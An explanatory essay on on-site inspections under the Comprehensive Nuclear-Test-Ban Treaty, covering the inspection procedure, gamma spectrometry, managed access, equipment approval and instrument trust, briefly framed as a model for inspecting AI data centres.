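# Restricted inspection equipment and managed access under the nuclear test ban, and what they suggest for inspecting AI facilities

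## The test ban, its inspections and what a gamma spectrum reveals

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, everywhere. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and most states have since signed it, but it has never entered into force. So that states can check each other's compliance, the treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors and, where the sensors leave doubt, for on-site inspections, in which an international team searches a defined area to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place there. The team would carry radiation detectors into places that a government may have lawful reasons to keep secret, so the treaty also lets the inspected state limit what the detectors reveal. Inspectors of an AI data centre would face much the same conflict, since a measurement detailed enough to expose a breach of a future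 agreement could also expose the owner's trade secrets.

### The ban and its three bodies

Article I of the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) forbids each state party to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and obliges it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A state also may not encourage or take part in anyone else's explosion. The article sets no minimum yield, so even a very small nuclear explosion breaks the ban. The ban does not cover experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), for example, the United States blows up small quantities of weapons-grade plutonium, without starting a chain reaction, in tunnels once used for nuclear tests.

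The treaty creates an organisation in Vienna with three organs. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year, oversees the other two organs and approves the list of equipment that inspectors may use. The Conference elects the 51 members of the Executive Council by region: ten from Africa; ten from North America and Western Europe; nine from Latin America and the Caribbean; eight from South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East; seven from Eastern Europe; and seven from the Middle East and South Asia. The Executive Council decides whether an inspection goes ahead. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, processes the sensor data, looks after the equipment and sends out the inspectors.

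None of these organs exists yet, because the treaty that would create them is not in force. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the system in advance, and people usually mean this commission when they refer to the CTBTO, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. Robert Floyd heads it as Executive Secretary. The commission already receives data from the sensor network, the International Monitoring System. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations in this network, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactivity, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere and 11 that detect sound in the oceans.

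### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it, an unusually hard condition that gives each of them a veto. Those states all took part in the 1996 disarmament negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, so the list includes nearly every country that could plausibly have built a bomb.

Tonga ratified the treaty in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). But Tonga is not among the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can take effect, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times,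 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

Relations among the largest powers have recently made matters worse. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Moscow would resume tests only if Washington did so first. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports both statements. In mid-November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, promised a proportionate response to any American test and declined to rule out a return to testing, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion, which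 the Energy Department presented as a way to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The last US nuclear test was in 1992, and China's last acknowledged one was in 1996.

The ban carries considerable political weight and has a working sensor network, but no state has the right to demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

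### From a seismic signal to an inspection report

A dispute from February 2026 shows the kind of event that might trigger an inspection. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the US State Department, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, China's main nuclear test site, about 720 kilometres away. He thought it was almost certainly nuclear and alleged that China had muffled it by firing the device inside a large underground chamber. China called the charge groundless. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Floyd's organisation found two very small events twelve seconds apart and said that it could not determine their cause from those data. Both were far below the yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT that its network can reliably detect. Ben Dando, a seismologist at the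 Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, told NPR that the ratios of the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion, but that a weak signal at a single station could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

Seismology may well reveal no more than this about so small an event. If the treaty were in force, a state with such a suspicion could first ask the other state for an explanation, and the other would have to reply within 48 hours. The CTBTO text encourages this step but does not require it before an inspection request. Any state party may request an inspection directly, based on data from the international network, its own lawful technical intelligence, or both. The request must include the event's estimated place and time with margins of error, the boundaries of the area to search, and all the data behind the suspicion.

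The Director-General forwards the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for clarification, which the state must provide within 72 hours. The Council has to decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and approval requires at least 30 of its 51 members to vote yes. That is more than a simple majority (26) but fewer than the two-thirds (34) required for most other matters of substance. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

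The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request and start work within 72 hours of landing, so the first measurements begin at most nine days after the request. The team may have no more than 40 inspectors, except during drilling, and none may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state. They search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The inspection may last 60 days from the Council's approval, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 days, for a maximum of 130.

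The team begins with the less intrusive methods. For the first 25 days it may look around, photograph, measure gamma radiation, take samples of soil, water and air, and listen for aftershocks, the small tremors that follow an underground explosion as the rock settles. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques* describes a listening network of about 40 small arrays with four seismometers each. The team must send the Council a progress report by day 25. If the inspection continues, the team may also search for the cavity itself or for buried cables and pipes, using radar, magnetic and gravity mapping, and seismic surveys with artificial sources. A one-kiloton explosion 200 metres down could, depending on the rock, leave a cavity only about 17 metres across. Drilling into a suspected cavity for radioactive samples comes last.

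The voting rules shift in the inspectors' favour once they are in the country:

| Decision | What it takes in the Executive Council |
|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 votes in favour |
| Continue after the progress report | No vote; the inspection goes on unless 26 members vote to stop it |
| Drill | 26 votes in favour |
| Extend beyond 60 days | 26 votes in favour |
| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | No vote; the inspection ends unless 34 members object |

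At the end of an inspection, the inspectors report their factual findings, how far the inspected state cooperated, how much access it gave and what it offered in place of any access it refused. The state has 48 hours to comment on the draft and identify information it considers unrelated to the inspection. The Council judges whether anyone has broken the treaty, and can refer the matter to the Conference or, in urgent cases, directly to the United Nations.

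No one has carried out a real inspection under the test ban. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) notes that states may request one only after the treaty enters into force. Knowledge of how the rules would work comes from the treaty text, prototype instruments and exercises with invented scenarios. The three largest exercises are those in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. About 250 experts gathered for the Namibian exercise, which was due to run from 10 October to 20 November.

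### How a gamma spectrum works

A mine collapse or a large chemical explosion can leave a cavity and aftershocks, but neither leaves fresh fission products, the radioactive fragments that form when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. Inspectors rely largely on gamma spectrometry to find these fragments and distinguish them from the radioactivity in all soil.

Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive nucleus will decay, but a large number of them decay at a very regular rate. The half-life is the time in which half of them decay, and after a time *t* the fraction left is 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the half-life. Iodine-131, a fission product, has a half-life of eight days. If a team arrived nine days after an explosion, a little under half of the iodine would remain, and by day 60 about half of one per cent. This is why CTBTO wants samples taken as early as possible. Caesium-137, another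 fission product, has a half-life of thirty years. An inspection of Lop Nor today would have little chance of settling the argument about June 2020 with gamma rays. The iodine would be gone after some 290 half-lives. About 86 per cent of the caesium would still be there, but soils all over the world contain caesium-137 from the atmospheric tests of the last century, and the soil of an old test site probably contains more.

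Many isotopes give off gamma rays when they decay. Gamma rays are packets of radiation like those of visible light, but far more energetic. Their energy is measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is the energy an electron gains across a thousand volts. Each of these isotopes emits at its own fixed energies, which hardly any other isotope shares exactly. Caesium-137 emits at 662 keV, and iodine-131 mainly at 364 keV. A detector measures the energy of each ray and counts how many arrive at each energy, producing a gamma spectrum. Each isotope appears in the spectrum as one or more peaks at known energies. Analysts calculate the amount of an isotope from the height of a peak above its surroundings, after allowing for the detector's efficiency.

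In practice the peaks stand on a broad background. A gamma ray that deposits all its energy in the detector crystal counts towards the peak, but often a ray only knocks an electron aside, loses part of its energy and escapes. This is called Compton scattering, and the counts it produces spread out below the peak as the Compton continuum. In a single collision, a ray of energy *E* (in keV) can lose at most *E* × 2*E*/(511 + 2*E*), where 511 keV is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass. For caesium-137 this comes to about 477 keV. A strong caesium source therefore raises the count at every energy from zero up to 477 keV and may hide a weak peak from another isotope in that range. The counts at any one energy can also include some from isotopes whose peaks lie at much higher energies.

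How well a spectrum separates isotopes depends mostly on the detector's crystal. In sodium iodide, a gamma ray produces a flash of light, which a sensor converts into an electrical pulse. Only a few thousand electrons start that pulse, and their number varies by chance from one ray to the next, so rays of identical energy give slightly different readings. At 662 keV, the peak is roughly 45 keV wide. In germanium, the ray frees electric charges directly in the crystal, and freeing each pair takes only about three electronvolts. A 662 keV ray therefore frees more than 200,000 pairs, so the random variation matters much less and the peak is about 1.5 keV wide. Germanium must be cooled to near the temperature of liquid nitrogen, because at room temperature heat alone would free enough charges to swamp the signal.

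Inspectors need germanium detectors to identify the isotopes in a mixture, because sodium iodide detectors blur neighbouring peaks together. For example, a soil sample taken a few weeks after a test would contain zirconium-95, a fission product with peaks at 724 and 757 keV, and niobium-95, its decay product, with a peak at 766 keV. Sodium iodide merges all three peaks into a single hump, while germanium separates them, so an analyst can work out the amount of each isotope. Germanium also separates the main peak of iodine-131 from a peak only 12 keV away that belongs to lead-214, which occurs naturally in almost any soil. Sodium iodide detectors are still useful for a first sweep from a vehicle, because they can be large and fairly cheap and need no cooling.

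### What else the same spectrum contains

The same quality that makes germanium detectors useful to inspectors can also expose the inspected state's secrets. Suppose that the inspection area includes a plant that once enriched uranium for weapons, and that a little dust from it has settled in the soil outside the fence. The inspectors place a germanium detector there and count for an hour, looking for zirconium and niobium. They may find neither, but the detector records every energy in its range, so the spectrum also shows a peak at 186 keV from uranium-235 and one at 1,001 keV from a decay product of uranium-238. An analyst who subtracts natural radium's contribution to the 186 keV peak, and corrects for how strongly soil absorbs each energy, can estimate the enrichment from the ratio of the two peaks. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, ordinary reactor fuel three to five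 per cent, and weapons material around 90 per cent. The inspectors would therefore have learned something about the state's weapons programme even though the state had not violated the test ban.

A gamma spectrum can also reveal sensitive information about materials other than uranium. The relative strength of certain plutonium peaks indicates the mix of isotopes, and so whether the material suits weapons, while the amount of americium-241 shows roughly when someone last purified it. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 near a reprocessing plant depends on how long the fuel spent in a reactor. Cobalt-60 may come from a naval yard that services reactors or from a factory that sterilises medical equipment, where any secret would be commercial. The American plutonium experiments are an awkward case because they take place in the tunnels of a former nuclear test site, where an inspection team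 would want to go.

The treaty addresses this through managed access, a set of rules under which the inspected state may limit what inspectors see and measure while helping them reach an answer by other means. One rule lets the state limit radiation measurements to checking whether the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection are present. An instrument designed to follow this rule would report only on an agreed list of isotopes (the current list has seventeen that gamma spectrometry can measure).

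Suppressing part of the spectrum can make the rest harder for inspectors to interpret, as the uranium plant illustrates. The decay product of uranium-238 that emits at 1,001 keV also emits, more weakly, at 766.4 keV, and niobium-95 emits at 765.8 keV. Even a germanium detector cannot separate two peaks so close together. An analyst who can see the whole spectrum will notice the stronger peak at 1,001 keV and conclude that uranium accounts for at least part of the one at 766. If the instrument hides everything above, say, 800 keV to protect the uranium secret, the inspectors lose that check and might mistake uranium dust for the trace of a nuclear explosion. They could still look for the zirconium-95 that normally accompanies fresh niobium, but when the signal is weak, failing to find it proves little.

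## What inspectors may do and what the inspected state may close off

Part II of the treaty's Protocol sets out the detailed rules for inspections. Paragraphs 69 and 70 list the techniques a team may use and the stage at which it may start using each one. The team may not use any other technique. Paragraphs 86 to 96, on managed access, let the inspected state limit the team's work. Paragraph 89 lists protective measures the state may take, but the list includes the words "inter alia" (among other things), so the state may also devise its own.

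### The inspectors' list

| Technique | What inspectors look for | When they may start |
|---|---|---|
| Position finding | The edges of the inspection area and the coordinates of places in it | At once |
| Looking, photographing and filming, including in infrared | Equipment, cables, vehicle tracks, fresh digging | At once |
| Gamma measurements | Places with unusual radioactivity, and the isotopes behind it | At once |
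| Sampling of solids, liquids and gases | Signs that the event was nuclear | At once |
| Listening for aftershocks | Rock settling around a cavity | At once |
| Resonance seismometry (how ground vibration varies from place to place) and surveys with artificial seismic waves | The cavity and the rubble around it | Once the inspection continues past the progress report |
| Magnetic, gravity and electrical mapping, and ground-penetrating radar | Buried cables and drill casing, disturbed rock | Once the inspection continues past the progress report |
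| Drilling | Radioactive samples from the suspected cavity | After a separate vote in the Executive Council |

The list does not include interviewing a site's staff or reading its records. The team may ask the state to clear up an ambiguity, and the state must answer, but the treaty gives the inspectors no right to choose who answers. They must not look for or record information that is clearly unrelated to a nuclear explosion, and they must return any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

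The order of the stages reflects how quickly evidence disappears as well as how much each technique intrudes. During the negotiations, John Zucca of the American delegation led a group of experts that listed the traces a secret test might leave. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the group considered aftershocks, radioactive xenon and human traces such as roads and debris urgent, because they fade or because a state could quickly hide them. Cavities, rubble and radioactivity deep underground last much longer, so the surveys that look for them can wait. The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, a US government commentary on the Protocol, also gives a practical reason to wait, since many of the later surveys need heavy equipment and work best once the team has narrowed down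 the area.

The 25 days of the first stage run from the Council's approval, not from the first measurement. If the Council takes its full 96 hours to decide, and the team needs all the time the treaty allows for travel and preparation, five of the 25 days will have passed before work begins. The Council has 72 hours to consider the team's progress report, so if the team sends it on the last permitted day, the next stage might not begin until day 28. The US commentary points out that the Council could approve drilling before then, within the first 25 days, although a team would first need a good idea of where to drill.

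### What the state may cover, limit or postpone

The inspected state and the inspection team negotiate the details of managed access case by case. Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues explain this in *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (2013), which they wrote for the Preparatory Commission's legal service.

Discussion of what is off limits starts at the airport or border crossing where the team arrives. The head of the team presents an inspection plan. The state's officials brief the inspectors and may point out places they consider unrelated to the inspection. The team has to take these comments into account, but according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, they do not by themselves keep inspectors out. The treaty also does not name anyone to settle a disagreement about whether the team has changed its plan enough. To close a place off,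 the state has to use its powers under the managed-access paragraphs.

The simplest measure the inspected state may take is to cover displays, stores and equipment, so that an inspector can walk through a workshop without seeing the shape of a component under a tarpaulin. The state may also limit radiation measurements, and allow samples to be taken or analysed only to establish whether something relevant to the inspection is present.

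These restrictions count as restrictions on access, because the treaty defines access as both getting people and instruments into a place and carrying out inspection work there. A state that lets inspectors in but restricts their spectrometer must therefore try to give them another way to reach an answer, just as if it had refused them entry.

Inspectors may not enter buildings at any point in the first stage, unless a building houses the only entrance to a mine, a large cavern or another excavation. Even then, they may only pass through the building, as the state directs. Without this exception, a state could keep inspectors out of a test tunnel for weeks by putting a shed over the entrance.

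Once the inspection continues, the team leader may ask to enter a particular building. The request must state the purpose, the number of inspectors and what they intend to do. The team must also show that it needs to go in and could not do the work from outside. The two sides negotiate the terms. The state may impose restrictions or, "in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification", refuse entry.

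Some of the evidence decays during the delay. Even if the Council approved the inspection on the day of the test, less than a tenth of the iodine-131 would remain by day 28, along with about three-quarters of the zirconium-95, which has a half-life of 64 days.

### Restricted-access sites

The state can declare restricted-access sites to protect a larger area. Each site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all sites together may cover at most 50. Neighbouring sites must be at least 20 metres apart, and every site must have a clear boundary that inspectors can reach.

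A state that wants to protect as much as possible of a 1,000 square kilometre inspection area could protect twelve sites of 4 square kilometres and one of 2. Together they reach its limit of 50 square kilometres, which is 5 per cent of the area. If the twelve larger sites are squares with sides of 2 kilometres, the state could pack them four by three into a block about 8.06 kilometres long and 6.04 kilometres wide. Inspectors could walk with their instruments along the 20-metre-wide strips of open ground between the squares.

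The size limit and the strips keep inspectors fairly close to everything. No point in a restricted-access site can be more than about 1.13 kilometres from the boundary. That is the radius of a circle of 4 square kilometres, and a circle puts its centre as far from the edge as any shape of that area can. In a single circular site of 50 square kilometres, the centre would be almost 4 kilometres from the boundary.

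The state can restrict more than 5 per cent of a smaller inspection area, because the limit stays at 50 square kilometres. In an area of 100 square kilometres, it could restrict half. A state with something to hide would also put its restricted sites where the inspectors most want to look. It can wait to see where that is, because it does not have to present the size, location and boundaries of a site until the team seeks access to a place inside it. The US commentary describes this as additional protection for the state, which may never need to reveal some of its sites. An honest state has good reason to want this protection, since handing over a map of all its restricted sites on the first day would show a spy where to look.

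At the boundary, the team may set up equipment and take other steps the inspection needs, and it may look at all the open ground inside. How much it can learn from the boundary depends on the instrument. Seismometers around a site can pick up aftershocks from beneath the middle of it, and air samplers downwind might catch gas that seeps out. A gamma detector is much less useful there because air absorbs or deflects half of caesium-137's 662 keV rays within about 75 metres, so only about one in ten thousand would cross a kilometre undisturbed. Inspectors could carry a detector around the whole boundary of a large site and miss a patch of contaminated soil at its centre.

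The team must make every reasonable effort to do its work elsewhere before it asks to go inside. It must then demonstrate credibly to the state that it cannot carry out the necessary activities from outside and that it needs access to fulfil its mandate, the written instructions for the inspection. If it succeeds, some of the inspectors may enter for specific tasks, but no more than those tasks require. The two sides again negotiate the terms of access, and the state may cover sensitive equipment, objects and materials.

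### Who decides whether the inspectors get in

The treaty does not define "demonstrates credibly", and it sets no standard of proof or deadline for the negotiations. The inspectors have to convince the inspected state rather than a neutral third party. In practice, they would need measurements and a narrow request.

Suppose the state has declared a restricted-access site around the old enrichment plant from the earlier example. The team might show that its seismometers have located a cluster of small aftershocks beneath the site, that xenon levels in the soil rise towards the boundary, and that no sampling point outside is close enough to give a conclusive result. It could then ask for two inspectors to spend a day collecting soil gas at one named spot. This request would give the state little reason to fear for its enrichment secrets, whereas the state could easily refuse a request to tour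 the plant.

Inspectors have to build this case from outside, so the rule helps them least against a state that has sealed its test carefully. Little gas escapes from such a test, and the team may have no evidence except a few aftershocks.

Even when inspectors make a strong case, paragraph 88(c) gives the state the final decision on any access. The Protocol expressly allows a state to refuse entry to a building. For restricted-access sites, it requires the state to admit some inspectors once they have made a credible case, which Tabassi and colleagues describe as a duty to grant access. The US commentary gives more weight to the state's final decision and says that a state may need to deny access to certain areas in exceptional cases. In practice the two readings may not differ much, because the state also judges whether the inspectors' case is credible.

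In return, paragraph 88(b) requires a state that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the needs of the inspection by alternative means. Article IV of the treaty also requires the state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that it has complied, and forbids it to use managed access to conceal a violation. A disagreement about one building must not delay the rest of the inspection.

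The treaty does not list acceptable alternatives. A state that refuses entry to a workshop might let inspectors measure along the outside wall, bring out dust from a ventilation filter for both sides to analyse, or supply recordings from its own seismic stations. Inspectors can rely much more on a measurement they made themselves than on a filter or recording that the state selected.

The state must make an effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts, but they may remain unsure even if it does so honestly. No one at the site can overrule a refusal, but the team must record it in its report. Tabassi and colleagues expect the state's cooperation to be important when the Council examines the case. The Council or the Conference can ask the state to correct the situation. If the state does not, the Conference can suspend the state's rights under the treaty.

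A refusal would be weak evidence of a test, since innocent states have secrets too. It would look much worse if the state offered no useful alternative. Managed access does not entitle a state to refuse an entire inspection, and Tabassi and colleagues note that doing so would itself breach the treaty.

### Where the rules came from

The test ban took managed access from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments concluded shortly before the test-ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996. The UNIDIR history describes how the United States changed its mind about chemical inspections. In 1984 it proposed inspections at short notice, "anytime, anywhere". Some observers think Washington was posturing and never expected the Soviet Union to agree. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would agree, the American military, intelligence agencies and chemical industry had to think seriously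 about foreign inspectors on their premises. In July 1991 the United States proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave it guarded approval, while Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed any weakening.

After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors, and most states came to favour strong inspection powers. Australia then proposed a compromise that included British proposals for managed access. It let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States accepted the compromise, which became part of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

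Many of the same diplomats went on to negotiate the test ban. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a history by the negotiations' final chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, and his colleagues that describes the chemical convention as a "useful model to follow". The Canadian ambassador Mark Moher coordinated the talks on inspections in 1996, according to the Acronym Institute.

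The United States once again wanted strong inspections, with early access and simple decision-making. It accepted that some facilities might need protection, but insisted on a presumption of full access. Britain and France also wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, but were more willing to compromise on access and voting. Russia agreed with the United States on most technical matters but was more cautious about procedure. It wanted a right to regulate access, and suggested that instead of opening a closed area, a state could give convincing evidence that the area had no connection with the suspicious event.

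China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted inspections to be a rare last resort. China feared espionage and interference in its affairs. Israel worried mainly that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into sensitive facilities such as its nuclear site at Dimona.

Israel usually stayed close to the American position, but it asked for much more protection on access. It wanted inspected states to be able to exclude places at the outset and to exempt facilities on grounds of national security, proprietary rights, or health and safety. In exchange, a state that denied access would have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that no nuclear explosion had taken place there, and could not use the exemption to hide a test. Both conditions are in the final treaty in very similar words, although the chemical convention already contained a comparable duty to offer alternatives.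 Israel did not get the outright exemption, because the treaty limits the size of a restricted-access site and lets inspectors make a case for entering it.

The stages of an inspection were also a compromise. The United States proposed three phases in June 1994 and two in the summer of 1995, so that inspectors could arrive early without immediately using the most intrusive methods. China suggested up to 15 days of less intrusive work and then up to 30 more days, with a two-thirds vote before each phase. Russia and Britain preferred a single decision. Pakistan questioned the need for haste, arguing that a well-camouflaged test might release hardly any gas and cause hardly any aftershocks. The negotiators kept two phases but required only one decision to approve both.

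Disagreement over that opening vote nearly kept China from signing the treaty. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 already required a vote in favour, by a simple majority. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, wanted two-thirds and said that China could not sign unless the procedure reflected its concerns. He then offered three-fifths, and the United States agreed because it did not want China to walk away. The resulting requirement of 30 votes was the only substantive change to the draft treaty of 28 June.

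Neither Israel nor Russia thought the access rules addressed all its concerns, but both agreed not to reopen the text. Chalmers and Wingo add that Israel, India and Pakistan, none of which has ratified the treaty, had also pushed unsuccessfully for mandatory consultations before the Council considered any inspection request.

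## Who approves the equipment and how it is checked on arrival

The inspected state has the final decision on access, but it does not choose or approve the inspectors' instruments. Under paragraph 36 of the Protocol, the Conference of the States Parties approves one list of equipment for all inspections, and CTBTO's treaty text assigns this task to the Conference's first session. Any state may propose items for the list. If the states cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, so no single government can keep an instrument off the list.

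At that first session, nobody will know which states will later face an inspection. A government that argues for a powerful spectrometer has to accept that inspectors might use it near its own laboratories, but with a weak one they might miss a neighbour's test.

### From a proposal to a sealed case

The equipment list will have two parts. Core equipment serves the techniques that the Protocol allows, and auxiliary equipment is whatever else the team needs to work effectively and on time, such as tents and generators. If a state proposed a portable germanium spectrometer that displays only the relevant radionuclides, the spectrometer would be core equipment, because gamma measurement is a permitted technique.

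The rules for using the equipment belong in the Operational Manual, a handbook of inspection procedures that the Conference must also approve. Paragraph 36 requires these rules to take account of safety and confidentiality where inspectors are likely to use the equipment. For the spectrometer, the manual might specify which results appear on the screen, where the instrument stores its data and who keeps the storage card. In a draft specification for cameras, experts wanted a removable memory card, no internal image storage and a way to switch off any built-in Bluetooth or wifi, according to *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011). A state that keeps the card from such a camera can be fairly sure that it has the only copy of the pictures.

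The seismologists at the same workshop wanted entries on the list to be general enough that a minor upgrade, such as new firmware (the software built into a device), would not need fresh approval, but specific enough to match the equipment list for a particular inspection. This seems a sensible compromise for a seismometer. In a restricted spectrometer, however, the firmware may be what hides the rest of the spectrum, so an upgrade could remove that protection while the entry on the list stayed the same.

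Once the Conference has approved the spectrometer, the Technical Secretariat buys, stores and calibrates the units it holds permanently. It may also arrange for states to provide listed equipment, which those states must then maintain and calibrate. To calibrate a spectrometer, a technician measures a source of known strength and checks that its peak appears at the right energy (662 keV for caesium-137) and contains the right number of counts.

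Before an inspection, the Secretariat must certify under paragraph 38 that the equipment has been "calibrated, maintained and protected". It supplies documents and attaches seals to authenticate the certificate. A good seal breaks or shows marks if anyone opens the case, so an intact seal suggests that the contents have not changed since certification.

*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes a six-stage certification process that the Preparatory Commission's staff tried out in an exercise in April 2012. Rainier Arndt, who was in charge of equipment, explained that the last stage involves only paperwork and a signature. Technicians maintain, calibrate, test, clean and decontaminate the equipment in advance, because the inspection team must reach the country within six days of the request.

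Besides being approved by the Conference, the spectrometer must appear in the inspection mandate, because paragraph 42(j) requires the mandate to list the equipment for use in the inspection area. The Director-General may change this list later if a decision of the Executive Council makes it necessary, for example when the Council allows drilling. The Director-General must tell the inspected state of any change at once.

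The list was hard to prepare in the April exercise, largely because the equipment database was not fully working. Participants concluded that the mandate should contain a fairly simple list, with separate packing documents detailing the contents of each transport container. A simple list helps the inspectors because, if the mandate gave serial numbers, the state might refuse a spectrometer that technicians had substituted at the last minute for a broken one. But it also gives the state less to check the instrument against.

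### Thirty-six hours at the border

When the team lands, paragraph 51 lets the inspected state check, with team members present, that the Conference has approved the equipment and the Secretariat has certified it. The state may turn equipment away on only two grounds:

- It does not conform with the inspection mandate.
- It lacks the required approval and certification.

Apart from this, paragraph 50 forbids the state to restrict the entry of approved equipment that fits the mandate, or its use in accordance with the treaty. The state cannot refuse the germanium spectrometer on the grounds that it is too sensitive or that a sodium iodide detector would reveal less. According to the US government's commentary on the Protocol, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the state may not exclude equipment that is on the mandate's list and has been approved and certified.

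The words "in accordance with" the treaty allow managed access. According to the commentary, a state can still restrict approved equipment under those rules, for example by declaring a restricted-access site. A state that has to admit the spectrometer at the airport can therefore limit the spectrometer's measurements beside an old enrichment plant, but it would then have a duty to seek alternative means. A lawful exclusion at the border would not trigger this duty, because it applies to restrictions on access within the inspection area. An error in the paperwork could therefore hinder the team more than an open dispute at the plant.

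The state must do everything in its power to get the team and its equipment to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival, unless the two sides agree on another time. Checking the equipment does not extend this deadline. Each state must choose its points of entry so that a team can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours. According to the commentary, the deadline is longer than 24 hours partly to leave time for checking equipment. If the journey takes the full 24 hours, 12 hours remain before the deadline.

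The organisers of an exercise in September 2012 transported 65 tonnes of equipment, including enough tents to set up a base. To check that much in 12 hours, officials would have to get through more than five tonnes an hour, so they would probably concentrate on the spectrometers and computers and let the tents through.

Malcolm Coxhead, who played the inspected state's chief representative in the exercise, warned that arguments might arise at the point of entry. According to Sweeney's 2013 report, he wanted the manual to make clear that equipment checks should start as soon as possible, alongside the other formalities. Workshop participants also warned that a certification system that produced a lot of paperwork would slow everything down. A state that wanted to delay an inspection could presumably use the paperwork to do so.

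### What an intact seal cannot show

The state's officials can use the documents and seals to confirm that a spectrometer is of an approved type, that the Secretariat certified this particular item and that nobody has opened it since, but not that it has no hidden function. If someone had added a memory chip that secretly stored every full spectrum, the spectrometer would still pass its calibration, because the caesium peak would appear in the right place and at the right height. Outside the enrichment plant, its screen would show no zirconium or niobium, which would satisfy the officials, but the chip would leave the country with the uranium peaks stored on it.

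Calibration tests whether an instrument measures correctly, but the inspected state also needs to know that the instrument records only what it should. Of the three words in paragraph 38, only "protected" might cover this, and the treaty does not define it. The seismology group at the 2011 workshop said that future certification would have to take account of any measurement restrictions. Such a certificate would be more useful to the inspected state, but the state would still have to trust whoever did the testing.

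The inspected state might have particular reason to doubt a spectrometer that another government had supplied. Arndt listed four ways to obtain equipment for exercises: the Commission could buy it, borrow it from states on long-term loan, accept it as a contribution or rent it from a company. The treaty keeps nationals of the requesting state off the inspection team, but paragraph 40 does not stop that state from lending equipment. In principle, the requesting state could maintain and calibrate the spectrometer that inspectors bring to the inspected state.

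A suspicious state might want to open the case, examine the software or hold a piece of uranium in front of the detector to see what it records. Paragraph 51 does not expressly give it the right to do any of this, and opening the case would break the seal and could upset the calibration. The team could instead bring two identical spectrometers and let the state choose one to take apart, while the inspectors used the other. The state would have to make its choice without warning, because the two instruments might only look identical. The Protocol does not require this arrangement, and it would be expensive with germanium detectors.

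Iranian experts raised the question of software in 2011. Mohammad Hassan Zahmatkesh of Shahid Beheshti University gave the workshop a talk he had prepared with Mohammad Sabzian of Iran's foreign ministry. According to Sweeney's summary, the talk covered how to check equipment and software, as well as packing, the mandate and measurement restrictions. The summary does not include their proposals.

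### When the inspected state supplies the equipment

Inspectors have the opposite worry when equipment comes from the state under suspicion. Under paragraph 43(e), the Director-General may send the state a list of equipment asking it to make the items available to the team, and the team may ask for more during the inspection. Paragraph 59 requires the state to comply "to the extent it can". This avoids the waste of flying in trucks, generators or a drilling rig that the state already has nearby.

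Borrowing a measuring instrument would be much riskier. A state that had carried out a nuclear test could supply a spectrometer whose software removed most of the counts around 766 keV, where niobium-95 has its peak. If the inspectors checked it with caesium-137, they would still see a perfect peak at 662 keV. To detect the tampering, they would have to use a test source that emits close to 766 keV or repeat some measurements with their own instrument. Even a borrowed generator could harm the inspection if it kept breaking down, because the iodine-131 would decay during the delay.

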